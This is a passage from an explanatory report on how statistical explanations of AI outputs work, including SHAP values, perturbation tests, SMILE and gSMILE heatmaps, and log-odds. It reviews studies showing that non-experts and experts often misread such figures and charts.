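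The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It splits the credit equally between features that duplicate each other, such as the two records of one missed payment. If either "severe" or "fever" alone raised the share from 30 to 60 percent and having both added nothing further, each would have a SHAP value of 15 percentage points.

If a user deleted "severe" from the full prompt, the share would fall by 15 points, not by the word's SHAP value of 12.5 points. Calculating SHAP values exactly for 20 words would mean having the chatbot answer each of more than a million combinations many times, so software usually estimates them from a sample of combinations.

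### Comparing answers written in free text

The analyst could sort the chatbot's answers into two groups because only the advice to see a doctor mattered. Most answers are paragraphs that rarely repeat word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a method for such answers called distribution-based perturbation analysis, which has four steps:

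1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered one.
2. Use another model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are. One set of similarity scores compares the original answers with each other, and a second set compares original answers with altered ones.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores. This is the effect size.
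4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is, in essence, the proportion of these shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the real one.

The first set of scores measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. If the altered prompt makes no difference, the original answers should resemble the altered ones about as much as they resemble each other. To calculate the p-value, the method counts the real result as one of the shuffles, so if 29 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real divergence, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.03.

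The method shuffles the answers, not the similarity scores, because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent. An earlier version, in Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar's *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), shuffled the scores. The choice of test can greatly affect the result. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) compared language models' answers about sneakers with other answers about sneakers, so there was no real difference to find. In the larger comparisons, a standard sign test still reported a difference 50 to 70 percent of the time for most models. A test based on shuffling did so about 5 percent of the time, as it should.

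The divergence in step 3 is between two sets of similarity scores, not between the answers themselves. Suppose a pair of headache answers scores 1 for similarity if both give the same advice and 0 otherwise. About 51.5 percent of pairs of answers with "severe" match, compared with 49 percent of pairs that combine an answer with "severe" and one without. The divergence between these sets of scores is about 0.0003, while the divergence between the answers is 0.011.

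Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor". For GPT-4, the four medical roles gave effect sizes from 0.20 to 0.25. None was statistically significant, so chance could have produced effects of that size in this experiment. "Comedian" gave 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. The results also depended on which model created the embeddings.

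### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a change had no effect. With only 20 answers per prompt, the analyst would have missed the effect of "severe" even if the gap had still been 15 points. In their test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues also varied the patient's race. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17.0 percent of answers about Black patients and 14.3 percent of answers about white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from about 8 points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more, so they could not rule out a serious bias.

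In distribution-based perturbation analysis, a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in similarity scores. Rauba and colleagues warn that the answers may still differ in other ways. For example, the embedding may give almost the same numbers to "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets".

The comparison can also hide a change. Suppose half the original answers recommend a doctor and half do not, while every altered answer does. Two original answers match about half the time, and so do an original and an altered answer. With the same 0-or-1 similarity score, the divergence would be close to zero, even though the share of answers recommending a doctor had risen from half to all. Real similarity scores are finer than this, and an analyst can guard against the problem by also comparing the altered answers with each other.

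To show that two prompts have the same effect, an analyst first has to choose the largest difference that would not matter. If that is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie between −5 and +5 points.

### Statistical distances behind a heatmap

Some methods calculate statistical distances but show the user a heatmap. *Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE* (Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues, 2023) introduced SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations), a variant of LIME. Like LIME, SMILE fits a weighted sum to altered copies of an input, but it weights the copies differently.

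LIME measures closeness directly between the original and each copy. For data in tables, SMILE creates a cluster of slightly varied inputs around each of them and measures the statistical distance between the clusters, usually the Wasserstein distance W. It then turns the distance into a weight:

w = exp(−W²/σ²).

A copy at distance 0 has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. For a photograph, SMILE switches segments of the image on and off, then shows either the most influential segments or a heatmap of all of them.

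The distance in SMILE is therefore between inputs, not outputs. The original description is ambiguous at one step, but *Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026), a version for maps, states explicitly that the distributions are those of the inputs. A dark patch marks a large coefficient in the weighted sum, and the distance only helps to decide which altered copies count most. A user who knows that SMILE relies on the Wasserstein distance could easily assume that a dark patch marks a large distance between outputs.

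Aslansefat and colleagues tested SMILE against a model designed to fool explanation methods into highlighting an irrelevant feature. LIME assigned that feature 99.6 percent of the total importance, SMILE assigned it 32.1 percent and SHAP assigned it 24.9 percent. SMILE was much harder to fool than LIME, but SHAP, which doesn't use a statistical distance between inputs, did slightly better.

gSMILE extends the method to models that generate text or edit images. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) covers text, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* covers both uses. gSMILE removes or changes words in a prompt and calculates two distances for each altered version. The distance between the original and altered prompts sets the weight, as in SMILE. The distance between the original and altered outputs is the quantity that the weighted sum has to predict,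 so in gSMILE the colours do reflect changes in the output.

| Method | What the distance compares | What the distance is for |
|---|---|---|
| SMILE | Inputs | Weighting the altered copies |
| gSMILE, input distance | Prompts | Weighting the altered prompts |
| gSMILE, output distance | Generated texts or images | The change that the heatmap explains |
| Distribution-based perturbation analysis | Similarity scores between outputs | Effect size |
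| Yang and colleagues | Probabilities of the possible answers | Effect size |

For text, gSMILE uses Word Mover's Distance, a form of the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far the words of one text must move, in a space of word meanings, to become the words of the other. gSMILE also calculates a p-value for each output distance by resampling and discards altered prompts with high p-values. Discarding them could exaggerate the influence of the remaining words, because a prompt that barely changes the output is also evidence of how much the words matter.

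In its general description, gSMILE compares distributions of outputs. But *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* summarises the procedure for language models as comparing one text from each altered prompt with one text from the original prompt. With only one text from each prompt, a word could turn dark red because the chatbot happened to phrase its second answer differently.

The user sees only the prompt with its words in shades of red. For "What is the meaning of life?", the darkest words were "meaning" and "life". On that prompt, the weighted sum accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in output distances for each of three older language models. In a separate check with ten prompts, adding a meaningless symbol to the end of the prompt changed the explanations noticeably. The average overlap between the explanations before and after was 0.62, 0.45 and 0.44 for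 the three models, where 1 means complete overlap.

If gSMILE explained the headache prompt, "severe" might well be the darkest word. The colour would not show whether the word made the advice to see a doctor more or less common, because an output distance measures only the size of a difference.

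## Why do non-experts struggle with these statistics?

The analyst in the headache example can report the effect of "severe" as 15 percentage points, +0.61 in log-odds, a p-value of 0.03 or a divergence of 0.011. A reader may struggle with these figures because the arithmetic is too hard, the scale is unfamiliar, or a word such as "significant" means something different in everyday speech. The explanation may also leave out what the number is compared with, or put a simple number in a confusing chart. The right fix depends on the cause, since a better chart will not help someone who has never heard of log-odds.

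### Skill with numbers

The OECD's latest survey of adults' everyday skills covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 25 percent of adults scored at or below Level 1 in numeracy.

| Numeracy level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
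| 1 | 16.3% | Use decimals, common fractions and percentages in one or two steps |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out several steps, read stacked bar charts, judge simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Combine sources of data and cope with more formal terms |
| 4 | 12.2% | Solve multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings |
| 5 | 1.7% | Understand statistical concepts and judge whether data support a claim |

Adults at Level 1 can use percentages if the problem is stated explicitly, in informal language and with little other text. They could probably work out that going from 45 to 60 answers in 100 is an increase of 15. Turning log-odds of 0.41 into a probability of 60 percent requires an exponential, a division and knowledge of a technical term, which is far beyond Level 1.

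A person's level indicates roughly which tasks they can solve. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* explains that a person at the bottom of a level would solve about half of that level's tasks, and a person in the middle about two thirds. The averages also hide large differences between countries, with the share of adults at or below Level 1 ranging from 10 percent in Japan to 56 percent in Chile. An explanation that works in one country may therefore fail in another.

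Replacing the numbers with text would not help everyone, because 26 percent of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31 percent scored low in literacy, numeracy or both.

The survey measured general skills, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people could follow a particular AI explanation. Low numeracy also cannot explain why people who are good with numbers struggle.

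### Equal steps on an unfamiliar scale

Log-odds confuse even people who work with AI. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates risk for two people, Alice and Bob. The model adds up its features in log-odds, then converts the total into a probability. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25, and the model treats anyone at 0.50 or above as high-risk. Both want to know what will happen if one of their features increases by one unit. The coefficient for that feature, the change in log-odds per unit, is 1.61.

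To find out, they first have to turn the coefficient into a multiplier for the odds, which is e^1.61 ≈ 5. Each then converts their own risk into odds, multiplies by 5 and converts the result back:

Alice: 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.111, then 0.111 × 5 ≈ 0.556, then 0.556/1.556 ≈ 0.357.

Bob: 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.333, then 0.333 × 5 ≈ 1.667, then 1.667/2.667 ≈ 0.625.

Alice and Bob receive the same number as an explanation, but Alice's risk rises by 26 percentage points and she remains low-risk, while Bob's rises by 38 points and he becomes high-risk. Neither could see this difference without doing the calculation.

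Dervovic and colleagues tested this with AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training examples and enough of the test. In six cases, participants saw the three coefficients of a small model, an input and the model's output. They then said whether the output would rise or fall after a change to the input, and chose the size of the change from four options or answered "don't know".

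Participants did the same for a second version of each model, which the researchers had converted to work directly in probabilities. They chose the direction of the change correctly slightly more often with the converted models (95 percent confidence interval for the advantage, 3 to 16 percentage points). The advantage was much larger for the size of the change (23 to 50 points). With the log-odds models, the most common answer about size was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few answers were correct.

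However, the researchers did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, and even someone who can convert log-odds needs to know that the coefficients are in log-odds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how experts read an unlabeled coefficient than of whether they can do the arithmetic. An applicant who receives "+0.81" without a unit faces a similar problem and lacks the experts' professional experience.

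The converted version, called a linearised additive model, replaces the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with a straight line:

output = 0.5 + s/5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here s is the model's total in log-odds. A coefficient of 1.61 becomes 1.61/5.2 ≈ 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points for everyone, unless the output reaches the limit. In the example, Alice's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.56. These figures are slightly simplified, because the straight line would also change their starting risks, to about 0.08 and 0.29, but Alice would still end up below 0.50 and Bob above it.

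On public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, linearised models ranked risky and safe cases almost as well as the originals. The standard measure of ranking, which has a maximum of 1, fell by at most 0.003. The probabilities became less accurate by about half a percentage point on average. The biggest drawback is at the extremes, where the straight line turns any risk below about 7 percent into 0 and any risk above about 93 percent into 100. On one set of loan data, this happened to around 80 percent of the predictions from two of the models.

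A linearised model is a new model, so its coefficients describe the bank's decisions only if the bank uses the new model to make them. In the hypothetical bank's case, the loan-length effect of +0.81 would become 0.81/5.2 ≈ 16 percentage points, although the original model's output changed by only 10 points. The conversion also works only for models that add up separate contributions from each feature, so it can't simplify a chatbot, or a credit model in which the effect of heavy borrowing depends on everything else in the file.

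### Everyday words with technical meanings

The words used to describe statistics can mislead readers. Tromovitch (2015), in *The Lay Public's Misinterpretation of the Meaning of 'Significant'*, asked 1,103 native English speakers in the United States what scientists mean by a "significant" finding. Most chose from a list of answers, and the rest wrote a definition as if for a dictionary.

| Question | People | Correct | Took it to mean large or important |
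|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant", choice of answers | 611 | 8.5% | 50.6% |
| "Significant", own words | 242 | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| "Statistically significant", own words | 250 | 4.0% | 42.4% |

The share of correct answers to the multiple-choice question was half the 17 percent expected from random guessing, because the everyday meaning drew people towards a wrong answer. Adding "statistically" made this mistake less common, but most people still lacked a correct definition. Six of the 15 people with doctorates who answered the multiple-choice question got it right.

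Tromovitch counted the answer that the finding "is different than would be expected by chance" as correct. Etz (2015), in *The general public has no idea what statistically significant means*, points out that this wording is debatable too. A stricter definition would make the share of correct answers even less certain, but it would not change the fact that about half of the respondents thought "significant" meant large or important.

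Someone who makes this mistake could worry more about a tiny effect that is statistically significant only because the analyst collected many answers than about a large effect that isn't significant because the analyst collected too few.

People also misread the p-value as the chance that the finding is wrong. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advises writers not to say that a p-value of 0.05 means a five percent probability that the results were due to chance. Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that the change had no effect, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true.

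The share of significant results that are false can be much higher than the test's cut-off. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 words, of which 100 really affect a chatbot's advice. With a cut-off of 0.05, the test detects 80 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, or 5 percent. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36 percent, are false. A reader who took the cut-off as the chance that a significant result is false would expect 5 percent.

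The correct meaning of these statistics is hard to put simply. The NIH's alternative wording begins with two conditions, that only chance is at work and that many technical details of the study are accurate, and the NIH guidance says this wording is probably not worth including. *Concise, Simple, and Not Wrong* (2018) argues that a correct definition tends to be unintuitive and full of unfamiliar technical language. Training does not remove the problem. McCammon's *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students* draws on more than 30 studies of how people in that field misread such results.

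Tromovitch asked about the word "significant" but did not show anyone a p-value, so the survey does not measure how many non-experts would read "p = 0.03" as a 3 percent chance of error.

Non-experts can also be misled when an explanation leaves out the size of an effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Discerning Discoveries* describes a study of 800 adults by the psychologists Audrey Michal and Priti Shah on how people respond to science news with and without effect sizes. Participants tended to assume that a finding was large enough to matter when they weren't told its size. An AI explanation that says only that a word "significantly changed" the answer encourages the same assumption, both by using "significantly" and by omitting the size of the change.

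### A percentage of what?

Percentages are far more familiar than log-odds, but readers still need to know what a percentage refers to. The researcher Beltz, quoted by the University of Michigan (2024), notes that findings always rest on a comparison, while news reports often present them as absolute. Beltz suggests that readers make a habit of asking "Less than what?"

An experiment with medical explanations suggests that stating the comparison may not be enough. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One of their invented patients, Joyce, is 65, smokes heavily and has trouble swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9 percent. One explanation listed the output difference for each of her six most important features,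 including these:

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | none | +30.8% |
| Age 65 | age 40 | +28.7% |
| Indigestion | none | +22.1% |
| Heavy smoking | non-smoker | +17.7% |

The text says that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", meaning percentage points. Without that symptom, Joyce's estimated risk would be 1.1 percent instead of about 32 percent, so the symptom makes it almost 30 times as high. A reader could easily take the figure as a relative increase, from about 24 to 32 percent.

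A reader might also mistake each percentage for a share of Joyce's risk. Each difference is correct for its own comparison, but the six add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times the risk itself. This happens because several features strengthen each other, so removing any one of them takes away much of their joint effect.

Rago and colleagues tested whether 94 members of the public and 69 medical students knew what the percentages meant. They excluded five other members of the public who failed an attention check. Everyone saw two kinds of explanation, one based on SHAP values and one on output differences like Joyce's, with two patients for each. Each explanation had a short text above it on how to interpret the percentages. On the next page, participants had to choose the correct description from four options.

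The study reports the results as odds of a correct answer. As probabilities for a typical participant, they are as follows:

| Type of percentage | General public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 32% | 24% |
| Output difference for one feature | 24% | 39% |

Only the medical students' result for output differences was reliably better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and neither group did reliably better with one type of explanation than with the other. Yet most participants, like readers of a heatmap, could tell which feature mattered most without knowing what the amount meant. For at least three of the four patients, 72 percent of the public and 86 percent of the students identified the most important feature correctly.

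The researchers concede that the task may have been too hard. Participants had to recall the explanation from the previous page and choose between four abstract descriptions, so some may have understood Joyce's numbers and still picked the wrong one. But the correct description of an output difference closely matched the text they had just read, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain such low scores.

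### A distance without a unit

A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 is even harder to understand. People can picture 15 answers in 100, but nothing in daily life is measured this way.

Readers can misjudge a divergence even when they know that the maximum is 0.693. They could divide 0.011 by 0.693 and conclude that "severe" has less than 2 percent of the largest possible effect, although it changes the share of answers recommending a doctor by 15 percentage points. For moderate changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so doubling the difference roughly quadruples the divergence.

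| Share of answers with a certain piece of advice | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Rises from 45% to 50% | 0.001 |
| Rises from 45% to 60% | 0.011 |
| Rises from 30% to 60% | 0.046 |
| Rises from 0% to 3% | 0.011 |

The same divergence can also describe very different changes. If a chatbot went from never telling people to call an ambulance to doing so in 3 answers out of 100, the divergence would be about the same as in the headache example. A reader therefore cannot learn one meaning of 0.011 that applies in every case.

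Free text adds another difficulty because people have no agreed unit for how much two texts differ. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) talked readily about how similar or diverse a model's outputs were, but judged this by looking at the texts. Some needed a handful of outputs and others hundreds. They cared about the typical output, how much the outputs varied, where they diverged, and rare outputs that could affect safety. A single distance score combines these, so a reader cannot tell which has changed.

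Researchers have studied how people compare AI outputs, usually by showing them the text rather than measured distances between outputs. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) asked people in the United States to rate the similarity between two language model answers on a six-point scale, for many such pairs. Participants judged the answers directly because the researchers wanted a human standard for checking automatic measures.

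*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spotlight, a tool that compares two sets of outputs and lists words or phrases that are systematically more common in one of them. For example, if changing a doctor's surname in a prompt makes the resulting stories more often about men, the list might include "he" and "him". The researchers report that such lists helped people understand how the outputs differed. They chose words over simple metrics partly because such metrics can miss important aspects of long texts.

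None of these studies asked people to interpret a statistical distance, and there may be no published experiment in which non-experts have tried. The argument that non-experts would struggle with 0.011 is based on the properties of the measure and on their difficulties with more familiar numbers.

### Is the number or the chart at fault?

If the quantity itself is too complicated, redrawing the chart will not help much. Rago and colleagues could partly separate the difficulty of the quantity from the difficulty of the chart, because they showed output differences both as charts and as text, though they showed SHAP values only as charts. Half the participants compared SHAP charts with charts of output differences, and the other half compared them with the text. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation.

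| Explanation | General public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values as a chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Output differences as a chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Output differences as text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

When the researchers combined the results for text and charts, output differences scored higher than SHAP values in both groups. In separate comparisons, text describing output differences was reliably better than the SHAP charts, but a chart of output differences, the simpler quantity, was not. The public rated text higher than a chart of the same numbers, while the medical students rated the two about equally.

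Ratings of trust were less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP charts, while the medical students trusted the charts of output differences more than the SHAP charts. People were no better at recognising what output differences meant than what SHAP values meant, so their higher ratings are not evidence that they understood better.

Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP values as text because they could not think of a wording that was both accurate and manageable, so their experiment cannot show whether people would prefer the simpler quantity when both are in writing. But the difficulty of putting SHAP values into words suggests that the quantity is part of the problem.

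In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied only the chart used to show the same quantity. Across two experiments, 546 people saw SHAP values for the estimated price of a house. A bar chart gives each feature a separate bar. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the model's average estimate to its estimate for this house. A force plot puts them in a single strip, with features that raise the estimate on one side and features that lower it on the other.

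Each participant used two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each. Some questions asked which features mattered most, some whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and some what several features did together. The first experiment's statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
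|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of the effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot did worse overall, mainly among people who saw it first. Those who had already used another chart did not show the same disadvantage, so people can apparently learn to read it. The waterfall plot was designed to show how contributions add up, but it was not reliably better than the bar chart at this. Changing the colours and layout of the two more complicated charts in the second experiment made little difference.

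The type of question mattered much more than the type of chart, partly because of one question about what would happen to the estimated price if a feature increased. From the chart, 91 percent of participants inferred that the price would go up or down, but SHAP values do not contain this information. The value for the crime rate describes the effect of the area's actual rate compared with a baseline, and a further increase could have a larger, smaller or even opposite effect. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, since people expect crime to lower house prices.

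This mistake would matter to the refused loan applicant. After learning that low savings raised their risk, they may assume that every extra euro will lower it, whereas the model's risk estimate might fall only once savings exceed €2,000. No chart of SHAP values can correct that assumption, because the values don't show how the estimate would change if the applicant saved more.

All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public might do worse. Within this group, familiarity with charts made no clear difference, and people who knew more about AI scored slightly lower. But the participants rated their own skills, and the researchers did not test numeracy.

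Some lawyers also found SHAP charts confusing. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of an invented loan refusal to experts in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. Eight of the nine saw SHAP plots for the individual refusal, and opinions of these plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". One expert thought plain text would probably suit an average customer better.

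The experts split about evenly on whether the plots would let a customer contest the refusal. One argued that customers could contest it even without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to ask further questions. But most considered the plots inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

The legal experts were not much happier with a different kind of explanation, a table of changes that would have led to approval. Most of those who saw it thought an average customer would find it unclear, though a small majority thought it would help a customer contest the decision. The study included too few experts to show how common these views are, and it collected their opinions without testing what they had understood. It does show that legal expertise does not replace statistical training for reading a SHAP plot.

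### How much does each difficulty explain?

The experiments used different people and tasks, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how much each cause contributes to the difficulty. The largest measured effect comes from unfamiliar scales. Switching from log-odds to probabilities raised the share of correct answers about size by 23 to 50 percentage points among people who work with AI. The effect among non-experts is unknown. It could be larger because they know less about log-odds, or smaller because some would also struggle with probabilities.

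About half the adults in Tromovitch's survey misunderstood the word "significant". This is probably the easiest difficulty to avoid, because a writer can describe the size and uncertainty of an effect without using the word. Low numeracy is a more basic obstacle for roughly a quarter of adults, but the experiments on AI explanations provide little evidence about them. Graduates, medical students and AI professionals make up most of the samples, and even the study of the general public did not measure numeracy.

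Non-experts seem to struggle less with how the statistics are presented than with what the numbers mean. Replacing a force plot with a bar chart raised the chance of identifying the most important features by about 10 percentage points, and text made people feel they understood more. But participants who could identify the most important feature often did not know what its percentage measured, and 91 percent of those who used SHAP charts drew a conclusion that the values could not support.

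## What can a simple explanation hide?

The SHAP charts of house prices gave accurate numbers, but most people read more into them than they contained. *Explanation Navigator* calls explanations that lead to this mistake "leaky". Better wording might fix this, but it would not help if the explanation were wrong about the model, or if people's trust in it depended on the chart's design.

### Conclusions the explanation does not support

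In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often people notice that an explanation does not contain the answer to a question. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of models that rated a person's risk of a disease as high or low. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding came from how people read the explanations.

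Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how one person's result would change with two features, a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter one person's result, and the model itself. For each kind, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the correct answer to the other was always "cannot infer".

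| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The study reports the 39 percent directly, and its statistical model implies the other three figures in that column. Random guessing would give 33 percent.

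The researchers had picked the two features on the map at random, for example blood glucose and body mass index, but many participants concluded that these two had influenced the person's result most. Many also inferred from the bar chart whether raising a feature would raise or lower the risk, although the bars showed only how much each feature mattered.

Participants who understood the statements that the explanation settled were not reliably better at spotting the ones it left open. When the explanation was the bar chart or the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident in their answer than people who realised they could not tell.

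The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand and also the most often over-interpreted. But this pattern comes from only four explanations, each with its own format and statements, so it does not prove that ease of understanding causes over-interpretation. Some participants may also have used general knowledge about glucose and diabetes, or hesitated to choose "cannot infer" in a quiz. Participants chose it for about two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

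People can also believe they understand a whole model after seeing explanations of a few outputs. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) showed people a table of 16 loan requests, each with an estimated risk of default. Red and blue shading showed the SHAP values. Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 crowdworkers took part alone. Participants explored the table, wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict and then saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

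| Stage | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group answered 2.9 of the eight questions correctly and the crowdworkers 2.7, compared with 1.9 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested. By the end, the crowdworkers rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

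Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. In the supervised group, writing an explanation was enough to lower the ratings. The crowdworkers, who had explored the table for 3.8 minutes compared with the supervised group's 9.8, stayed confident until they saw their scores.

The last drop is weak evidence by itself, because almost anyone would lower their rating after getting five of eight questions wrong. The stronger evidence is that the crowdworkers' ratings did not fall while they were struggling with the questions. However, no group took the test without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the overconfidence came from the SHAP values.

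The shading hid that a feature's effect depended on the others. SHAP values are averages, so a participant who saw a few striking cases could easily miss this. Some participants remembered a rule such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk" and overlooked another feature that had also mattered.

### Highlights that do not show what the model learned

Few developers can guarantee that an explanation is faithful, as Xuan and colleagues did. In a well-known earlier case, a model had to tell horses from cars, and a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one of the two groups, so the model seemed to be using it as a shortcut. That conclusion assumes the heatmap would not have highlighted a watermark that was no help in telling the groups apart.

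In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on some of the photographs and trained models under three conditions.

| Photographs with a watermark in training | What a model could learn about it |
|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | It is a clue to "dog" |
| 50% of dogs, 50% of cats | It is no clue, but it covers part of the picture |
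| None | Nothing |

The researchers then gave every model the same test photographs, once with the watermark and once without. They applied five attribution methods and calculated this ratio for each heatmap:

average importance of a pixel in the watermark area / average importance of a pixel in the whole image.

Under all three training conditions, the ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the watermark had been a clue accounted for only 2 to 3 percent.

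The models had learned different things. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The model that had learned the shortcut did so 92 percent of the time on photographs with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 79 percent of the time when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The model from the second condition scored 89 percent on both sets of photographs. A person looking at the heatmaps would have had little chance of telling the two models apart.

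Each comparison rules out a different explanation for the bright watermark:

- **The photograph without a watermark** shows that the area was not already important because of what lay underneath.
- **The model with equally common watermarks** shows that the watermark did not need to be a clue. This model might still have had to process the watermark in order to see the animal through it.
- **The model with no watermarks in training** had no chance to learn that kind of correction, yet its heatmaps highlighted the watermark even more strongly.
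- **The two models that had seen watermarks in training** show that novelty cannot be the main reason, although it seems to add to the effect.

The remaining possible explanation is salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture. An edge-detecting filter, which uses no model, also gave the watermark a high score. In another test, the researchers reversed how the software stored brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the new models were about as accurate. With two of the five methods, the watermark now reduced the importance of its area under all three conditions. These methods apparently respond to the stored numbers themselves.

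A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training. The fifth, Deconvolution, reacted to the change only when brightness had been a clue.

The heatmaps were not entirely wrong. The model that had never seen a watermark became somewhat less accurate when one appeared, so the watermark did affect its outputs. But an auditor could not conclude from the heatmap, as they would want to, that the model had learned to use the watermark as a clue. To test that, the auditor could add the watermark to many photographs and see whether the output moved consistently towards "dog".

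Clark and colleagues used one common type of network and each method's default settings. They did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion, so the results may not apply to those methods. The results still weaken the case for relying on heatmaps to find shortcuts, the task where heatmaps had helped people most. Snow behind a husky is also visually striking, so a heatmap might highlight it even if the model had learned to ignore it.

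### Trust that depends on the chart

Developers often hope that a clear explanation will make people trust a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when that trust is undeserved. The study's model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it approved 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women.

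In the first part of the study, 438 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, each saw one of six kinds of explanation for the same seven loan decisions. Two of the applicants differed only in sex, and only one got a loan. Participants answered questions about what the model had done, whether it seemed biased and how much they trusted it.

People who understood the explanations better trusted the model less. The correlation was −0.28, so differences in comprehension accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in trust. Perceived bias seems to explain the link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

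0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63.

Once the researchers allowed for perceived bias, comprehension had no detectable effect of its own. People distrusted the model because they had noticed that it treated women worse, not merely because they understood it.

A correlation cannot establish that order of events, so the researchers ran three experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
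|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added to a chart that had only implied them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model, explained in the same way | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| The same unfair model, with a design that made bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

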